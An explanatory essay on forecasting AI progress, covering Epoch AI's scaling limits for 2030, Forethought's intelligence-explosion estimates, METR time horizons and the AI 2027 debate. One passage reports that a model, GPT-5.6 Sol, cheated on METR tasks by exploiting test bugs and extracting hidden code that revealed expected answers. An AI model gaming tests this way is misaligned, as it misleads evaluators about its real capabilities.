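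This is the best case for his forecast. Critics had claimed progress was stalling, and he said it would continue. He also wrote in 2024 that models "still mostly don't think before they speak" and that a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, might change that. Reasoning models appeared a few months later. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. They estimate that capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though their method also found accelerations in 38 percent of simulations that contained none.

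The same evidence weakens his explanation. He predicted the size of the gain fairly well, but much of it came from models learning to reason at length. In his terms, that is unhobbling, the category he left out of the sum. A forecaster who counted only GPT-5's training compute would have expected very little improvement.

His central claim, that a model will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, is still unresolved. Even if it comes true, researchers would need a measure of algorithmic progress that does not vary by a factor of 20 depending on the method to show that the count of orders of magnitude was a good reason to expect it.

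## Estimates of how far growth can go

Aschenbrenner's count assumes that developers can keep adding orders of magnitude for several more years. Other researchers have estimated how far growth could go. Epoch AI has estimated the limits on a training run in 2030, such as the supply of electricity. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has estimated much more distant limits, such as the least energy a computation can use.

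### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, examines whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That trend would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's. The table gives Epoch's 80 percent interval for the largest run each resource would allow, with the geometric mean as the middle value.

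| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Middle (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ |

Latency is the delay while chips finish a step and pass on the result. Each batch of training data must go through the model's layers in order, and the next batch must wait for it, so latency limits how much adding chips can speed up training.

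The data limit has the widest range, partly because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. Epoch assumes that developers use 20 tokens per parameter, so a run on D tokens takes 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP. A tenfold error in the estimated supply of data therefore produces a hundredfold error in the limit.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

Epoch AI calculates the power limit by simulation, drawing each input from a range. Its central figures give nearly the same answer by hand:

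1. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Growth of 15 percent a year would raise that to about 90 by 2030.
2. Ordinary computing, such as web services, would need about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI.
3. The company with the most capacity might have 33 percent of this and use 80 percent of its share for one run, or about 8 gigawatts.
4. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so 8 gigawatts would run 4.7 million of them. Epoch expects chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, which makes this equivalent to about 19 million H100s.
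5. Each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation for six months, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second step is the most sensitive to error because it subtracts one large number from another. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year instead of 15, only about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, and at 20 percent, about 59. Moving the growth rate five percentage points either way changes the final answer by a factor of two or three.

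The calculation also assumes that a company can train one model across many sites. Epoch expected the largest single campus to have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, enough for a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch estimated that connections between sites could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### When a limit can be uncertain

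A very uncertain estimate of a limit can still show whether growth will reach that limit by a given date. The interval for latency spans a factor of 33, but its middle is 1.9 orders of magnitude above the trend. The margin rule gives a more than 99 percent chance that latency would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This conclusion would still hold if the true limit were ten times higher than Epoch thinks, whereas a forecast of the largest run's size would be wrong if it missed by a factor of ten in either direction.

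Fast growth also makes the date it reaches a limit less sensitive to errors in estimating that limit. If growth is fourfold each year, a tenfold error changes the date by only 1.7 years.

The middle estimate of the power limit, however, is the same as the level the trend would reach, so there is only an even chance that the supply of power would be enough. A more precise estimate would therefore be valuable.

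A training run needs power, chips, data and time, so the lowest of these limits determines how large it can be. When the limits are uncertain, the lowest one tends to be below even the smallest of their median estimates, because any of them could turn out unexpectedly low. If four independent limits each had an even chance of exceeding some value, all four would exceed it only one time in sixteen.

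If Epoch's four limits on training runs are independent and follow normal curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance that each allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 50 percent for power, 80 percent for chips, 82 percent for data and over 99 percent for latency. The chance that all four allow it is the product of these, about 32 percent. The lowest of the four limits has a median of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the median for power alone.

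The limits are not independent. Companies that expect to buy more chips also arrange more power, and Epoch's model includes a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of the two. Correlation raises the 32 percent, but even perfect correlation would raise it only to 50 percent. Epoch nevertheless calls a run of this size "very likely" to be possible. That is hard to justify from the ranges alone, but Epoch says it chose conservative inputs, such as assuming that nobody would build more power supply than utilities and analysts were forecasting and that AI-generated training data would contribute nothing.

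Epoch's analysis estimates what is feasible. It puts the cost of the chips for such a run at around $200 billion but doesn't predict whether any company will choose to buy them.

### Which limit looks tightest now

Chip supply looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. That was 10 to 15 percent of the world's capacity, which implies a world total of about 14 million H100 equivalents. A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 16 million. If one run can use 26 percent of all chips, as Epoch assumes, the world would need about 62 million by the end of 2030, so the total would have to grow by a factor of only 1.35 a year.

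Chip sales are still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024 Epoch had expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in the whole year.

If chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year while chips do 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, the electricity they need will roughly double annually. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the AI capacity of American data centres at about 5 gigawatts. At that growth rate, capacity would pass the 30 gigawatts in the calculation above in less than three years and reach about 140 gigawatts after five, almost a third of the average power the United States generated in 2023. Power supply will therefore probably limit growth in chip sales before the capacity of chip factories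 does.

Two later forecasts of the power needed are consistent with the 8 gigawatts above. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI concludes that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch projection, in which the leading supercomputer of June 2030 needs 9 gigawatts. However, all three figures come from Epoch, and the later two extrapolate demand instead of measuring what utilities can supply.

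Construction time also limits growth, though the original four limits include it only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that data centres of over a gigawatt usually take years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. In 2024 Epoch thought developers could get far more power than its estimate if they planned three to five years ahead. For a run in 2030, they would have to plan by about 2027.

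Data is still the least certain of the four limits. The largest known training sets have grown from about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to at least 36 trillion. Epoch estimates that the indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which could grow to 750 trillion by 2030. By the formula above, 750 trillion tokens would allow a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly below the middle of the range for the power limit. Mixture-of-experts models might use up the available text with a tenth of that compute or less.

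Data may therefore be a tighter limit than power, depending on whether developers can replace text with other training data. Epoch expects images and video to roughly triple the supply. Models can also generate training data, and Epoch calculates that this might only double the compute a run needs. Generated data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. If it works more widely, data may not be a limit, and power looks like the tightest of the four limits.

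Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still concludes that the growth can feasibly continue to 2030. It says the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend are shortages of chips or energy, a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and the automation of AI research.

### The distant limits

Forethought's estimates concern a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI and progress becomes very fast. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or use robots to build more chip factories. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short research note, estimates how much each loop could increase effective compute.

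| Source of growth | Room for growth (OOM) | Running total (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 32 |

The estimate for chips relies on Landauer's principle, the same physical limit that Carlsmith applied to the brain. The principle allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips achieve about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Current chip technology can deliver only about 2 of these. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go beyond the limit.

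Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Raising that share 100 times and capturing 3,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth would allow growth by a factor of 300,000. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply energy by another factor of a billion.

These hardware estimates are rough, but they are precise enough to show that the physical limits are far away. An H100 performs about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so starting from that chip would add half an order of magnitude to the distance, too little to affect this conclusion.

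The software estimate has much weaker support. Forethought compares the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime's learning with the 10²⁹ FLOP it assumes a future GPT-6 would take to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, as Forethought also assumes, human learning would be 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for improvements on human learning, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

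Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give some reasons for the additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but, at one data point a second, takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. A language model with that many parameters would ideally train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. If brains follow the same rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. People also spend little of their time studying their profession, which might add another factor of 3 to 10.

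Nobody knows whether the rule for language models applies to brains, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this part involves a lot of guesswork. The comparison with human learning also depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the 5 orders of magnitude shrink to 3. The assumption about GPT-6 has already failed, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP even with a seven-month run. But the argument depends instead on how much compute the first AI able to automate research will need, which is still unknown.

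### From distance to speed

A distant limit does not imply fast progress. If software improves by a factor of 3 a year, 12 orders of magnitude will take 25 years. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, and note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit. They separately estimate the chance that progress would speed up, ignoring human obstacles such as regulation. Their estimate is about 50 percent with the software loop alone, 75 percent with chip design added, and 90 percent with chip production as well.

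They also expect delays, because training a new model takes about three months, producing enough chips of a new design takes many months, and building factories takes years. They therefore consider it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to far beyond it within days.

Davidson and Houlden model the software loop in detail. They suppose that a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing hardware stays the same. Better software then provides more AI labour, which improves the software further. In their model, the growth rate of software S is proportional to

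S^(λα − β)

Here λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, α is the weight of labour relative to computation for experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r = λα / β is greater than 1, where r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2. They reach it by adjusting a measurement from image recognition:

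| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Measured gain in training efficiency for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is only 0.08 orders of magnitude above 1, the value at which the conclusion changes, and several of the adjustments are larger than that. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 58 percent of the range is above 1, so their statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate restates the range they chose.

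Even if r is 1.2, the acceleration is weak. Their median for λα is 0.3, which makes β 0.25 and the exponent 0.05, so making software ten times better would speed up progress by only 12 percent. Most of the speed in the middle case comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. They estimate this jump at a factor of 8, with a range of 2 to 32. The evidence for it includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers imply a factor of about 10, and a simple economic model that gives 15.

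In the model's main results, AI has a 60 percent chance of making more than three years of progress in a single year and a 20 percent chance of making more than ten. A year of recent progress is about one order of magnitude of effective compute.

### How much depends on the distance

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI that can automate research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the limits of software. Ten years of progress requires at least 10 orders of magnitude, so the forecast of more than ten years depends on where in this range the true distance falls. Only about half of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is above 10. Three years of progress would be possible even if the distance were only 6 orders of magnitude.

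The distance between current software and its limits also affects r. The last adjustment in the table comes from assuming that this distance is 10 orders of magnitude and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. With a distance of 6 orders of magnitude, the same calculation reduces r from 1.7 to 0.85, and progress slows down from the start. The distance has to be at least 7.3 orders of magnitude for r to stay above 1.

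After the AI takes over, r keeps falling as software improves. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one sixth of the remaining distance. With 10 orders of magnitude left, acceleration would stop after 1.7 of them, although progress would continue. Distant limits matter in this model mainly because they slow the fall in returns, an effect that Davidson and Houlden assumed rather than measured. They say the pattern of decline could be too aggressive or too conservative.

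The short version of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* in Forethought's newsletter gives a potential increase of 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. That total includes better chips and enormous numbers of new factories, so it doesn't show what software could do alone.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. The answer depends partly on whether extra researchers can make up for a fixed amount of computation. Testing a new training method takes chips, and a million AI researchers would still have to share their company's chips.

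Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that labour can always substitute to some degree for computation, and they call this assumption important. In reply to the worry that a shortage of chips would slow progress, they cite researchers' own estimates. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by only 40 percent. From this and other assumptions, *AI 2027* calculates that automating research would make software progress 21 times faster. But the researchers were guessing about conditions that none of them had worked under.

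*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the opposite extreme, a model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In that model, a software explosion with fixed training compute would soon stop, even if software were still 12 orders of magnitude from its theoretical limits.

Two of that paper's nine authors, including the economist Tom Cunningham, discuss its conclusions in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They ask whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than arguing over what counts as recursive self-improvement. Progress could speed up and then stall if data, training compute or experiments run short, or if AI becomes good at research without improving as much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any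 of these obstacles overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

That is a weaker claim than Forethought's 50 or 60 percent, and the evidence supports it better. METR describes the paper's numerical estimates as a very loose first draft. It is least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which r and the initial jump are meant to capture. AI companies have begun to publish data on this, and the paper lists further figures that would help.

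Early figures could still be misleading. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several observers have noted that agents can now contribute to research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a company may see a burst of easy improvements when it first uses an agent, then much smaller gains once those run out. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find, which they cannot learn from the early gains.

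## From task length to a capability threshold

Because nobody knows how much effective compute an automated researcher would need, some forecasters instead extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do. Their usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could take over coding or research, counts the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplies that number by the doubling time. Cotra's forecast similarly divided a gap in compute by a growth rate.

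### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
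3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80 percent.

A curve of this kind has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is then h / 4^(1/β). For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a page of forum comments, gives METR's results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two values imply a β of about 0.8, which would put the 99% horizon at only half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

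A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The people METR times are new to the task, so a "2-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. Someone who knew the project might be much faster. With a 2-hour horizon, the even chance of success is an average across 2-hour tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be very different. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

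### Counting doublings

If H is the required horizon and h is today's, then

waiting time = log₂(H / h) × doubling time

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or 7 doublings. Reaching three working years would take another 1.6 doublings.

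The doubling time depends on the period measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's current estimate as 4 months. Kokotajlo leads the group and was the lead author of *AI 2027*.

| Doubling time | Years to a horizon of one working year | Years to three working years |
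|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 196 days | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, AI would reach a one-year horizon between December 2027 and early 2030.

The doubling time matters more than a threefold disagreement about the required horizon. At 4 months per doubling, tripling the requirement adds about six months, while going from the fastest rate in the table to the slowest adds two years. Raising the requirement would add two years only if it rose 64-fold, from one working year to 64. An estimate of the requirement to the nearest power of ten is therefore good enough for this calculation, since a tenfold error moves the date by about 13 months. If the requirement is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, however, the date is uncertain by more than three years.

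### How long today's horizon is

The figure for Mythos is a lower bound because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR labels any measurement above that length unreliable. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain because most are estimates. Of the 31 tasks that METR put at 8 hours or more in January, it had timed people on only 5.

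Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4 months.

Scoring rules can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. At 4 months per doubling, a one-year horizon is 30 months away if we start from the lower value and less than 12 months away if we start from the higher one. METR considers neither value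 a reliable measure of what the model can do.

The starting point also depends on the chosen success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon of Mythos as 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability therefore has to add two doublings, which take eight months at Kokotajlo's rate.

### How fast it doubles

METR's choice of tasks affects the trend as well as each model's horizon. With the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new set and mostly the same models, it is 131 days, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

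Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes, so some of the fast growth since 2024 may not recur.

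The easy stretch can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. That growth was all above the easy stretch, and it amounts to 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. But the Opus 4.6 figure is noisy, and its interval implies a doubling time of anywhere from 2 to 5 months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks and made her forecast look much too conservative. The recent trend, a doubling time of 89 days, would have given about 80 hours, so the choice of trend changes the forecast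 by a factor of four even over a single year.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the paper adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The 16-hour horizon for Mythos comes from the older tasks, so anyone who counts doublings by combining it with horizons from the new tasks could mistake a change of tasks for progress.

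### Benchmark tasks and real research

Good performance on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR's researchers had already listed many differences between the tasks and ordinary work. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and mistakes in them seldom carry a penalty.

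A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the date at which the threshold is reached. Naam compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with what Google and OpenAI report about their own research tasks. At 80 percent success, he estimates the real horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. Each gap is a little over 5 doublings, which would take less than two years at 4 months per doubling.

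A difference in growth rates would matter more, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. The company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. The table shows METR's type of curve fitted to these estimates for two ranges of task length, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
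| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as Kokotajlo assumes, but the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the task lengths in the data, so the 19-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But Naam, using OpenAI's more detailed figures, also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

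A forecaster who starts from the real horizon of 16 minutes and keeps the one-year requirement would count the difference between METR's tasks and real work twice. People who set the requirement at a year or more on METR's scale do so partly because they expect its tasks to be easier than real work.

### The horizon that automation would require

Nobody has yet automated all of a company's coding, so estimates of the required horizon rest on judgement rather than measurement. The AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Until early 2026, the median estimate of Kokotajlo, who follows the field closely, was that this would require an 80% horizon of three years. He then cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

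The cut contributed less to his new forecast than the faster doubling time did. In the same update he reduced the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Starting from an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the simple calculation gives:

| Required horizon | Doubling time (months) | Doublings | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 5.5 | 10.6 | 58 |
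| Three years | 4 | 10.6 | 42 |
| One year | 4 | 9.0 | 36 |

The faster rate moves the date 16 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another 6. Eli Lifland, who works on the forecasts with Kokotajlo, moved his median by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030. His new doubling time is 4.5 months, and he has not reported lowering his requirement. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than the table implies because his model also lets progress speed up as AI does more of the research.

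Opus 4.6 raised the current horizon, supported the faster doubling time and led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. If METR's estimate for that model was too high, the resulting errors in all three inputs make the forecast date earlier.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that no one knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now gives more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

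The target is clearer in this version, but the starting value is less certain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, as something like a lower bound. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey, which may be too high. The wait would be 45 months starting from an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because forecasts based on horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, though most avoided looking at the results first. Such a bias would affect all three forecasts, so their agreement would not reveal it.

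### The argument over AI 2027

The original *AI 2027* forecast of 2025 also relied on extrapolated time horizons. In June of that year, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) criticized its calculations at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the critique argued that the forecast used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, without enough evidence for that shape.

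The shape of the curve can matter more than any other input. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon passes every possible requirement by then. Tripling the requirement from one working year to three adds 3 months, so choosing such a curve largely determines the forecast date, regardless of the requirement.

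A superexponential curve can be justified in principle, because a system that could do any task a person can, regardless of length, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But the data available when the scenario appeared did not favour such a curve. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. A superexponential curve would produce the faster doubling seen since 2024, but a single step up to a new steady rate would look the same over so short a period.

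Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found a few mistakes, most of which they would fix, and they paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they wrote that the criticisms did not significantly change their median date, but later added that the resulting corrections plausibly would. Lifland had released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared, and titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but not most of them.

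Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for errors he had not found. In 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate.

### How the 2025 predictions have fared

The first checks went against *AI 2027*. In the replies to tdo in August 2025, one commenter noted that the scenario needed a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of that month, but the best score was about 75 percent. Another thought GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the superexponential curve, which showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. This commenter could not see how any model would reach 4 hours by then.

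None did, but Mythos reached 4 hours only a few months later, so on METR's scale the curve was much closer than it had looked in August. Part of the jump came from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by more than half.

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own scenario and judged that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as it had predicted, which would bring an Automated Coder in 2028. Later that year they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and how they combined them, and calculated that a pace of 75 percent would bring one in mid-2027. The later estimate left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which the first had included, so the rise may overstate how much progress sped up. They also counted some misses, including that China had not merged its AI projects and that public attention to AI had grown much less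 than they expected.

Naam judges the scenario far more harshly because he compares it with real research tasks. He estimates that *AI 2027* overstates the length of task that AI can do inside the companies by a factor of more than 100. Both assessments can be right, because the scenario predicted a benchmark fairly well, but the benchmark is a weaker guide to research than *AI 2027* and many readers assumed.

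In November 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. His warning came amid alarm over a METR study of possible feedback from automated research at Anthropic. The study found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before METR published the report, so outside forecasters cannot check how much of that speedup to include when they estimate a doubling time.
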